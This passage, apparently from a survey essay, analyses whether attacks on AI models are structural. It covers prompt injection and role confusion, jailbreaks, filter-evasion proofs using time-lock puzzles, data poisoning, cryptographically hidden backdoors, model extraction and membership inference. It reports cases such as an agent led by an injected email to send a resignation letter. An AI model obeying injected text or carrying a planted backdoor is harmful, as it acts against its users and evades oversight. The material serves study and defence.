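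However, Anthropic's result is compatible with the proposal because it concerns concepts that a neuron contributes at the same moment. A network can let two concepts share a neuron because they seldom occur together, so on ordinary inputs the neuron would nearly always serve one of them at a time. An attacker can build the rare input on which they do occur together. Cammarata's estimate is harder to reconcile with heavy sharing, but a neuron with one main function may also have weak side effects, and the arithmetic of 10,000 small weights shows that weak effects can add up to a large one when they line up. His estimate also comes from a language model, whereas the real network that Gorton and Lewis studied classifies images. A better test would count how many concepts each neuron of an image classifier carries while the classifier is under attack, and compare networks that differ in sharing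 but not in how they were trained.

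## The case that language models cannot keep instructions apart from data

A language model's input contains both instructions and the data they apply to, unlike an image classifier's, which is only the picture it has to label. The developer and the user write the instructions, but the data, such as a web page or an email, may come from a stranger. People who consider prompt injection a structural weakness argue that nothing inside the model reliably separates the instructions from the data.

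### One sequence of tokens

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can read web pages and send email. In the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation, the developer tells the model never to send files outside the company. A user asks for a summary of a supplier's web page, and the software fetches it.

The software joins the system prompt, the request and the page into one string and cuts it into tokens. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "send" has the same embedding in the system prompt as in the supplier's page. The model then uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again.

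Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model can draw only on what training stored in its weights and on the string of text it is given. Its own earlier replies are part of that string, so if someone deletes one, the model has no other record of it.

Developers label the parts of the string with role markers, special tokens that show where the system prompt, the user's message or a fetched document begins and ends. These labels began as a formatting trick. In 2020, a model given "What is 1+1?" might continue with "What is 2+2?" instead of answering, so people wrote their prompts as scripts with speakers named "User" and "Assistant". ChatGPT's developers turned the names into special tokens in 2022, and developers later added roles for tool output and the model's private reasoning. Outsiders usually can't insert a real marker, because the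 provider's software breaks a typed copy into ordinary tokens.

The markers are therefore hard to forge, but nothing forces the model to act on them. When a program tries to open a file, the operating system checks its permissions and can refuse, but a role marker triggers no such check. It is another token that influences the calculation, and training adjusts the weights so that the model tends to follow instructions in the user's section but not those in a fetched page. David C writes that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", which is why he sees no counterpart to the parameterised queries that stop SQL injection.

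### What models learn about roles

In ordinary training data, the user's words follow a user marker, sound like something a user would write, and appear in a predictable place. A model can lower its loss by relying on any of these cues, but an attacker can manipulate all of them except the marker. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether defences against prompt injection teach models to tell roles apart or only to memorise known triggers. According to Ye and colleagues, the paper's experiments showed that models trained to separate roles can learn to rely on the text's position instead.

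Ye and colleagues looked for the cue inside the model. They took snippets of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in the markers for five roles in turn: system prompt, user, private reasoning, answer and tool output. They recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes at each token). They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell from these activations which markers surrounded a token. The words were identical in all five versions, so the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

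They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a model from OpenAI whose weights anyone can download. With the correct markers in place, the probe gave tokens from the model's private reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. This fell to 83% when the researchers removed every marker, and was 85% when they wrapped the whole conversation in user markers. In that last case, the probe gave the same tokens only a 2% probability of being user text. The reasoning has a recognisable style, with phrases such as "The user wants", and this style had the same effect on the activations as a reasoning marker, even when the text was inside user markers.

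To imitate prompt injection, the researchers put users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool markers, as if they had arrived in a fetched document. In four open models, the probe still gave these messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and at most a 20% probability of being tool output. These scores also predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to get an agent to give away a file, the success rate was 2% when the hidden command scored lowest as user text and 70% when it scored highest.

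Willison (2026), a software developer, took the study as confirmation that models can't distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted input. The podcast *Security Now* devoted much of an August episode, *Tokens in the Stream* (TWiT, 2026), to the study, and the episode's summary describes prompt injection as "possibly unsolvable".

That goes further than the evidence. The probe measures one direction in the activations, and the experiments show that style and markers both shift the activations along it. A model might still record the true marker in some other direction. Researchers could look for such a record by training a probe on passages whose style and markers conflict, and if it exists, developers could train the model to use it. The four models also have only 20 to 120 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues call the flaw structural, but they list better training as one way researchers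 might still produce clean boundaries.

They also report that the leading closed models now mostly resist their attack, in which an outsider's text imitates the model's private reasoning. They think these models have learned to reject reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, which would mean that the models still rely on style. Outside researchers can't check this with a probe because the developers keep the weights secret.

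### How attention mixes the sources

Attention is the step in which a language model combines information from different tokens. The model has many layers, and in each one it updates the list of numbers at every position by taking a weighted sum over the tokens it can see. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split this sum according to where the tokens came from:

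new h_c = Σ_{j in T} α_cj W h_j + Σ_{j in U} α_cj W h_j

Here h_j is the list of numbers at position j, and c is a position that affects what the model does next. T is the set of trusted positions, such as those in the system prompt, and U is the set of untrusted positions, such as those in the web page. W is a table of learned numbers that transforms each list, and α_cj is the attention that position c gives to position j. The same W appears in both sums. The attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so any attention c gives to the web page is unavailable for the system prompt.

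Suppose a single number represents how strongly a position favours sending a file to an outsider, with negative values counting against it. Each trusted token contributes −1, and each untrusted token, which comes from a web page, contributes +2. If the page receives 30% of the attention, the result is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.1, which is slightly against sending the file. If different wording on the page raises its share to 40%, the result is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = +0.2, which favours sending it. A real model has thousands of such numbers and many layers, but the page's author still influences the outcome through what the text contributes and how much attention it receives.

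Developers can't set the attention weights on untrusted text to zero, because the assistant then couldn't summarise a web page. In most chat models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a web page can't change the numbers stored for a system prompt that precedes it. But the answer comes after both, and every token of it is computed from both.

### The inseparability theorem

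Pant and colleagues use this sum in a proof that, according to them, makes perfect prevention of prompt injection impossible in models of the present kind. They define a property called Semantic-Faithful Control. It concerns only the model's decisions about actions, such as whether to refuse a request, use a tool or save something to memory. Let s be the trusted text and let u and u′ be two untrusted texts with the same meaning. The property requires that

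if u ≡ u′, then control(s, u) = control(s, u′)

where control(s, u) stands for the probabilities of the possible decisions. The model may refuse a request because of what it asks, but not because of its spelling, its encoding or a meaningless string at the end.

This property is an odd stand-in for security because it requires only consistency. A recruitment model that follows every hidden instruction to approve a candidate, however the candidate words it, satisfies the property, while a model that never follows hidden instructions violates it if a spelling mistake moves the probability of a legitimate tool call from 90% to 91%. So even a flawless proof about this property would not quite be a proof about prompt injection. The property does capture some real attacks. Pant and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers found meaningless strings that made several models comply with harmful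 requests they would otherwise have refused.

The proof has three steps:

- **Telling where text came from.** If trusted and untrusted text can produce the same internal state, no method that looks only at this state can always identify the source.
- **Reaching the decision.** Untrusted text receives some attention, so it enters the calculation that determines the model's actions.
- **Covering every wording.** A message can be written in endlessly many ways, and training includes only finitely many of them. Correct behaviour on those examples does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

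For the step about sources, Pant and colleagues use a standard formula from statistics. If half of the text is trusted and half is not, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart is

½(1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the internal states that the two kinds of text produce. Each kind of text has some probability of producing a state in a given set, and TV is the largest difference between those two probabilities across all sets of states. It is 0 if both kinds of text produce every state equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same state.

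Suppose there are only three possible states, A, B and C. Trusted text produces them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and untrusted text 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. The largest difference in probability is 0.5, for example for A alone, so TV is 0.5. The best strategy is to guess "trusted" for A and "untrusted" for C, and to toss a coin for B. This strategy is wrong 25% of the time, which matches the formula. If TV were 0.98, the error rate would be ½ × 0.02 = 0.01, or 1%. An agent that read 10,000 passages a day would then misjudge the source of at least 100 of them on average.

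An attacker may do much better than that average. The 1% could arise because the model always mistakes 2% of untrusted passages for trusted ones and judges everything else correctly. Anyone who learned to write such passages could then pass for a trusted source every time. Pant and colleagues also give a version of the formula for attackers who choose their text, but they don't estimate its value for any model. Neither version gives the success rate of an attack, because a model that mistakes the source of an order may still refuse it for another reason.

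The formula gives an error above zero only if the internal states for trusted and untrusted text overlap. Single embeddings do overlap, since "send" has the same embedding everywhere, but nobody expects a model to identify a source from one word out of context. The states that matter are deeper in the network, where the model has combined each token with its surroundings. The researchers assume that these states overlap too, arguing that complete separation would contradict the idea of processing both kinds of text in a shared space. This doesn't follow, because two sets of points can share a space without overlapping. For example, one number in each state could always be positive for trusted text and negative for untrusted text.

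A model could in principle compute such a number from the role markers, provided that outsiders cannot forge them. Pant and colleagues treat the markers as forgeable because they belong to the same vocabulary as everything else. That is true of some systems, but not of those where the provider's software breaks up typed copies of the markers. How much the internal states overlap therefore depends on training and has to be measured.

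The researchers compared 300 public system prompts with 300 ordinary user messages in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They measured maximum mean discrepancy, which compares averages over the two sets, not TV. The discrepancy was 0.61 at the first layer they examined, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at the last layer. Two sets of states can have any of these values and still never overlap, so the results can't show that TV is below 1.

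The step about wordings would apply to nearly anything that learns from examples. Training on a finite list of sums doesn't guarantee that a network will add every other pair of numbers correctly, yet the network may have learned to add. The main proof shows that a defence cannot guarantee the right decision on an unseen wording, but towards the end the researchers conclude, without proving it, that the defence fails on that wording. When they tried five injection techniques on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, both refused every time. The injected text changed the length and phrasing of the answers, which shows that it affected the models' computation, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not strictly violate their property.

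They also exclude designs that enforce the separation, for instance by processing trusted and untrusted text in separate networks or by leaving decisions about tools to an outside program. So the theorem supports calling the problem "built in" at most in the middle sense, as a weakness of present architectures. It is still a sound reason not to expect a guarantee from training alone. The proof does not address how often a well-trained model fails.

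### Behaviours that training makes rare

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this training usually makes bad behaviour rare without eliminating it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions a suitable prompt can bring the behaviour back. They write the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture:

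P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α the share of the bad one before anyone has written a prompt. Every sentence in the prompt is evidence about which component is at work. If an attacker writes sentences typical of P₋, the model's later output shifts towards P₋. The number of sentences needed is at most about

(1/β) (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

where β measures how much evidence each sentence provides and ε is how close the model's behaviour must come to that of the bad component.

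Wolf and colleagues estimated that log 1/α lies between 18 and 30 for models in Meta's LLaMA family, and β between 5 and 20. If log 1/α = 20, the bad component starts with a share of about one in 500 million. If β = 10, each sentence multiplies its odds by roughly e¹⁰, or 22,000, so after two sentences the two components have about equal shares. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives (20 + 2.3 + 1.4)/10 = 2.4, so the attacker needs three sentences. If further training made the bad component a million times rarer, the formula would add only 1.4 sentences.

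To test this, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to show an undesirable trait and used its sentences as prompts for the ordinary chat version. The chat version took on the trait after roughly three sentences, about as many as the theory predicted. A standard prompt telling it to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. The estimated β was about five times larger for the chat version than for the model before safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out.

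The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The bad component must stay bad whatever the prompt contains, and each new sentence must keep providing evidence for it. If training removed the behaviour completely, α would be zero and the theorem would not apply. But developers can't tell an α of zero from an α of one in a trillion by sampling the model's answers.

The assumption about evidence may not hold for a chatbot that can tell its own words from a user's. Suppose the two components differ only in how the assistant replies to vile messages, and users write the same messages in both. A vile message would then be no evidence about which component is at work, and β would be zero for the user's sentences. The attack works to the extent that a model treats other people's text as a sign of its own character. The experiment suggests that Llama 2 did so, and the later findings of Ye and colleagues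 on style are consistent with this.

Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting the length of prompts might help, because it takes a longer prompt to make a better-trained model misbehave. By their estimates, though, the limit would have to be a few sentences, which would rule out most work with documents.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Many companies also place a filter in front of a model to reject dangerous prompts. The filter is usually a smaller model, because running a second large one on every message would be expensive. Ball, Gluch and colleagues, including the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that for some models no such filter can work.

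Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of encrypting a message so that anyone can read it, but only after a set amount of computation. The best-known version starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. There is no known way to skip steps without knowing the two prime factors of n. The puzzle's maker knows them and can take a shortcut.

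For example, if n = 35 = 5 × 7 and r = 3, squaring r ten times modulo n gives 11, the remainder when 3 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024 is divided by 35. Someone who knows the factors can replace the exponent 1,024 with its remainder after division by (5 − 1) × (7 − 1) = 24, which is 16, and get the same answer with four squarings. For numbers hundreds of digits long, this shortcut can save an enormous amount of work.

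The attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle and hides it in an innocent-looking prompt. A language model uses random numbers to pick each word it writes. The attacker replaces these numbers with the encrypted request, which looks just as random, so the prompt reads as naturally as any other. The target model recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

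The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, as most cryptographers believe, that harmless prompts vary enough to hide a message in, and that the filter does not use the model's internals. Under these assumptions, there is a model that no fast filter can protect. Ball and colleagues built that model for the proof, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived, since it searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle. An ordinary chatbot doesn't do this. An attacker could openly ask one to decode a scrambled passage and follow the instructions in it, but a filter could then reject any prompt with a passage it can't decode.

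Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real thefts, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. A milder version of their argument doesn't need a contrived model. If the large model understands a rare language or an unusual code that the small filter does not, the filter has to block harmless messages or let some harmful ones through.

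Filters on a model's answers have more information than filters on its prompts, because they can read both the prompt and the answer. Ball and colleagues prove that these filters can also fail, even if they run for longer than the model. However, their proof counts an answer as harmful if it contains a puzzle with a harmful solution, and the puzzle is too hard for any practical filter to solve. The closest real case would be an answer whose harm nobody can recognise in advance, such as a business plan with a subtly discriminatory effect. The proof does not show that a filter would miss a plain recipe for a poison.

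The paper concludes that safety can't come from filters outside the model. Its theorems prove only that no method of building filters works for every possible model. A company can't cite a general principle to show that its filter is sufficient, but tests on its own model may still show that the filter stops most attacks.

### What officials and developers say

In his December 2025 post, David C warns that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually correct an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with language models they can only reduce the risk and the damage. He adds that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate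 the remaining risk. He also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

Later that month, OpenAI described an attack on the agent in its Atlas browser, which can read and act on a user's email. The company's automated attacker had placed a malicious message in a test inbox. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the message and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that the company has since trained the agent against such attacks. It adds that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult.

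In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), told a London conference that prompt injection was still an unsolved architectural problem, as Poireault reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026).

David C and Fogel rely on the same single-sequence argument, so these statements are not independent confirmations. OpenAI's admission is somewhat stronger evidence because the company sells the product and would benefit from being able to call it safe. None of the three claims that attacks usually succeed.

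### The reply that people are deceived too

People also take in instructions and information through the same eyes and ears, and fraudsters exploit this. An accounts clerk may pay a forged invoice because it looks like a real one. Companies still employ clerks, but they require a second signature for large payments. By this reasoning, language models can still be fit for work without a guaranteed boundary between instructions and data, but employers should ask how often a model is deceived and how much damage it can do.

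OpenAI has adopted this comparison. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away information or access. The company says its goal for Atlas is for users to be able to trust the agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

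The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to the comparison with scams because people can be trained to recognise a scam, whereas OpenAI must find a technical fix for its agents. It argues that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users. The point about responsibility is fair, because users can't repair the model. The contrast between training and a technical fix is weaker, since developers also train models to recognise attacks.

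A clerk and a model differ in larger ways. As Ye and colleagues note, people have no trouble telling their own thoughts from someone else's speech, because thoughts and speech reach them in different ways. A clerk who reads a convincing letter may believe it, but won't mistake it for a decision the clerk has already made. A fraudster who deceives one clerk also still has to deceive the next, who may be more suspicious, while a text that deceives one copy of a model will often work on every other copy. Attackers with access to the same model can test thousands of versions in private before they send one. But the developer can also correct every copy at once with one round of retraining, which no employer can do with its clerks.

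## Attacks that follow from learning on other people's data and answering queries

Language models are open to prompt injection because they read text from strangers. Most models also learn from data that strangers wrote, and many answer questions from anyone who pays. Both practices expose models to other attacks, and developers can't simply stop either, because a model that learned nothing from outside data or gave no answers would be useless.

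### Poisoning

Training adjusts a model's parameters to fit examples, so anyone who supplies them influences the finished model. Papernot and colleagues add that if a model keeps learning while in use, an attacker can change it gradually through the inputs it receives.

Suppose 250 web pages name the mayor of a small town, and nothing else in the training data does. A good model should learn the name. Now suppose an attacker wrote all 250 pages and the name is false. If the pages read exactly as honest ones would, the training data are the same in both cases, so training produces the same model. No learning method can accept the name in one case and reject it in the other without further information, such as which websites are trustworthy. Poisoning is therefore built into learning from other people's data, but only for falsehoods that look like honest data and that the rest of the data does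 not contradict.

We can't infer from this argument how much poison an attacker needs. Earlier experiments usually assumed that attackers control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. On this assumption, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text.

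Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

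Each poisoned document consisted of a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, even though those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

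A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counter what the model learns from the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps that include poison. When they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, it needed more poisoned examples in total if each batch contained many of them. They also planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a general model into an assistant. This backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and its success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

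The main experiment tested a nearly harmless behaviour, producing gibberish. Anthropic explains that researchers can measure gibberish directly in a freshly trained model, whereas many other backdoors show up reliably only after fine-tuning. It adds that earlier work found more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code, harder to plant. The study did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the safety training that commercial models receive. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor.

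Later work suggests that the figure of 250 does not carry over to harder behaviours. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a backdoor that would survive clean fine-tuning and make a software agent run a harmful command. The attack failed in every run with 250 documents, although they ran each of these configurations only once. When poison made up 0.1% of the training data, the backdoor survived, and it worked more often in larger models. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned a small model towards another harmful agent behaviour. They found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the attack did not work with fewer than 750.

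An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often text posted in website comments would get there, using simulated comments to avoid disturbing real sites. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of crawled pages. About 71.9% of the simulated comments survived when pages were converted to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the developers' filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a success rate of about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the data would have to try roughly 190,000 pages.

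Graf and colleagues also tested what happens when developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed gibberish of the kind Souly and colleagues used, but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. The example of the mayor would lead us to expect this, since a filter can recognise gibberish but not a plausible lie. Developers can also train several models on separate parts of the data and let them vote, which limits the influence of any small group of pages, good or bad.

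### Backdoors planted by whoever trains the model

Many organisations use models that somebody else trained. Neural networks are useful because they can represate almost any rule, but that includes a secret one, and nobody can read a rule off millions of weights the way a programmer reads code. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that these properties let a dishonest trainer hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company then sells applicants small changes to their applications, such as different final digits in the amount requested, that guarantee approval.

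One version of the backdoor uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key that can sign any message and a public key that anyone can use to check signatures but not to produce them. The company adds a signature check to the model. The check treats part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's answer; otherwise the answer is unchanged. A bank that tested the model on a billion ordinary applications would have practically no chance of submitting a valid signature by accident.

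The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. If it holds, nobody without the secret key can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, even if they have the weights. Someone who examined the network might still notice the signature check, so this version guarantees secrecy only against people who can just submit inputs and see answers.

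The other version hides the backdoor even from somebody who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a simple kind of model that computes many features of the form

cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b))

and classifies x by the sign of their weighted sum. Here g is a list of random numbers, ⟨g, x⟩ is the sum of its products with the inputs, and b is another random number. Training sets only the weights in the final sum. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data, but chooses the lists g so that, for a secret list s, every ⟨g, s⟩ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to any input then shifts every cosine by half a period, which reverses its sign. If the weighted sum was 2.4, it becomes about −2.4, and the model gives the opposite answer.

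To detect this backdoor, a tester would have to distinguish the chosen lists from random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this is as hard as certain problems of finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, which cryptographers believe are intractable and already use as a basis for encryption. They also built a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer, which is hard to detect because it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a large random graph. The drawback of these backdoors for the attacker is that anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get s and use it on every other input.

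Commercial models go through much more training than these simple ones, in which the random layer never changes. Goldwasser and colleagues did not settle whether a backdoor hidden in the initial random numbers would survive that training. They proved that a signature backdoor can survive it, because a trainer can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but no longer changes under further gradient descent. The proofs show that no general test for backdoors can exist if the cryptographic assumptions hold, but they don't show that anyone has hidden a backdoor in a large language model.

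A user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. This cancels the effect of triggers much smaller than the noise, but a trainer who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved that removal is sometimes possible whatever the trainer did to the model, provided the correct answers have a suitable structure.

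Their method draws on an older idea from computer science called random self-reducibility. Suppose the correct answer is 3x, keeping only the remainder after division by 7, and the model is right except at x = 5, where the attacker has made it answer 0. To get the answer for 5 without asking about it directly, the user picks a random number, say 4, and asks about 4 and about 5 + 4 = 9, which leaves remainder 2. The model answers 5 and 6, and the difference, 6 − 5 = 1, is the correct answer for x = 5. With only seven possible inputs, a random choice would hit the bad one fairly often, but if a model is wrong on one input in a million, a pair of random questions hits a wrong answer at most about twice in a million tries. The trick works because 3(x + r) − 3r = 3x, but image labels follow no known formula of this kind.

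Attackers who can only poison the data have less power than a dishonest trainer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who teach a model a rule for recognising triggers only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If no efficient method can learn the rule, poisoning can't plant it.

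Kaneko tested this on four language models with lists of 16 numbers, each between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models recognised the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, based on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The result helps defenders who have already seen an attack, since they can learn the whole rule instead of only blocking the triggers they have seen, but a defender who doesn't suspect a backdoor has no labelled triggers to learn from.

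### Copying a model from its answers

Every answer reveals the value of the model's function at one point. For a simple model, a few points are enough to recover the whole function. Suppose a spam filter has weights for only three words, adds a constant, and reports its score. An attacker who knows the three words sends four messages:

| Message | Score | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | −1 | The constant is −1 |
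| "lottery" | 2 | The weight of "lottery" is 2 − (−1) = 3 |
| "winner" | 1 | The weight of "winner" is 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| "meeting" | −3 | The weight of "meeting" is −3 − (−1) = −2 |

The filter has four unknown numbers, and each message gives one equation. An attacker needs n + 1 queries to recover a linear model with n weights and a constant, as long as none of the answers can be predicted from the others. Sending "lottery lottery" instead of "meeting" would have added no information, because the first two answers already imply that its score is 5.

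Hiding the score gives only limited protection. If the filter reports a probability of spam computed with the logistic function, the attacker can convert it back to a score; 88%, for example, corresponds to about 2. If the model gives only a label, the attacker can search for inputs where the label flips, because the score there is zero. Where inputs vary continuously, halving the search range 20 times locates such a point to within about a millionth of the original range. With enough of these points, the attacker can calculate all the weights up to a common factor, which doesn't affect the labels.

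Large neural networks have far too many parameters for such a direct solution, but parts of a language model are linear. In its last step, the model multiplies an internal list of numbers by a fixed table to get a score for every token. If the internal list has 4,000 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, every set of 100,000 scores is a weighted sum of the same 4,000 patterns. An attacker who collects slightly more than 4,000 full sets of scores can work out the number of patterns and recover the table, except for the choice of coordinates.

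Researchers have recovered the last layer of some commercial language models in roughly this way, using access that any paying customer had. Providers can make this particular attack harder with a patch that reveals less about the scores. The patch doesn't stop a rival from training a new model on the written answers, which can reproduce much of the original's behaviour without recovering any of its weights. Providers can limit the number of queries or ban suspicious accounts, but they can't withhold the answers, because those are what they sell.

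*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey of attacks on data and models, adds that a copy of a model can help an attacker recover the original's training data as well as prepare evasion attacks.

### What a model reveals about its training data

A model is often more confident about a record it trained on than about a similar one it didn't train on. Membership inference uses this difference to infer whether a record was in the training set. For example, if a model gives the correct label for a patient's unusual scan a probability of 99%, and models trained without that scan give it 40%, the scan was probably in the first model's training set. The obvious remedy is to try to train models so that they don't memorise individual records.

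Vitaly Feldman has argued that some memorisation may be necessary for high accuracy. He considers data with a few common kinds of case and a long tail of rare ones, many of which appear only once in the training set. A learner can't distinguish an outlier that will never recur from the only example of a kind that will. If it ignores the example, it will have to guess whenever that kind recurs.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 images in ten classes, and 2,000 of the images are each the only example of their kind. Suppose each of these kinds also makes up, on average, one in 10,000 future images. Together they account for 2,000/10,000 = 20% of future images. A model that memorises the 2,000 labels classifies that 20% correctly, if images of the same kind share a label and the model recognises the kind. A model that guesses on those images is right one time in ten, so its overall accuracy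 is 18 percentage points lower.

The conclusion depends on the assumptions behind those figures. Memorising single examples would gain almost nothing if every kind were either common enough to appear many times in the training set or too rare to matter later. The argument also assumes that the labels of rare kinds can't be inferred from the common ones. If a model could work out a rare bird's class from what it has learned about other birds, it would not need to memorise that example. Better general knowledge, for instance from training on other data, may therefore reduce the need to memorise.

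Feldman's argument concerns labels and does not imply that a language model must be able to reproduce someone's phone number. But if a model has to memorise a record's label, its answer for that record depends on whether the record was in the training set, which is what membership inference detects. Wang and Luan report that attackers can extract training data by generating many candidate texts and using membership inference to keep those that appear to have been in the training set. Poisoning can make membership inference easier.

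Differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one record can change the model, reduces this leakage. If Feldman is right about the data, it also lowers accuracy, mostly on rare cases. A hospital would then have to choose between protecting the privacy of patients with unusual conditions and diagnosing them well.

### The attack classes compared

A weakness can be built in because it provably affects any model that does the task, because current designs and training methods produce it, or only because nobody has fixed it yet.

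| Attack | Property that opens it | Can a patch close it? | Sense of "built in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The model uses any pattern that predicts the label, including fragile ones | It can stop known attacks, but fragile patterns remain | Present designs and training |
| Prompt injection | The model reads instructions and data as one sequence | It can make attacks rarer, without a guarantee | Present designs |
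| Jailbreak | The model adapts its behaviour to the prompt | It can stop known wordings | Present training; a proof covers models that keep some bad behaviour, under strong assumptions |
| Poisoning | Examples change the parameters | Filters can remove gibberish, but not every plausible falsehood | Any learner, for falsehoods that look honest and that other data do not contradict |
| Backdoor planted through poisoned labels | The model can learn a rare rule from few examples | Often, once defenders have enough labelled triggers | Not fixed so far |
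| Backdoor planted by the trainer | The model can contain a rule that nobody can read from its weights | Not by detection in general; removal sometimes works | Proved for some models, under cryptographic assumptions |
| Model extraction | The model gives accurate answers | Limits on queries and detail slow it down | Any model that answers enough queries accurately |
| Inference about training data | The model fits rare examples | Only in part; less memorisation can mean lower accuracy | Any highly accurate model, if the data have a long tail of rare cases |

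## The case that better training can remove most of the weakness

Researchers who expect better training to remove most of the weakness agree that classifiers rely on fragile features because ordinary training rewards only accuracy, but they think developers can change what training rewards. They reason similarly about a language model that obeys a command in a web page. Its developers trained it to follow instructions, and they can also train it to ignore some.

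### Training against a search for attacks

For classifiers, the main method is adversarial training. Its standard form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They began by stating what a robust classifier should achieve, instead of listing attacks it should stop:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(h_θ(x + δ), y) ]

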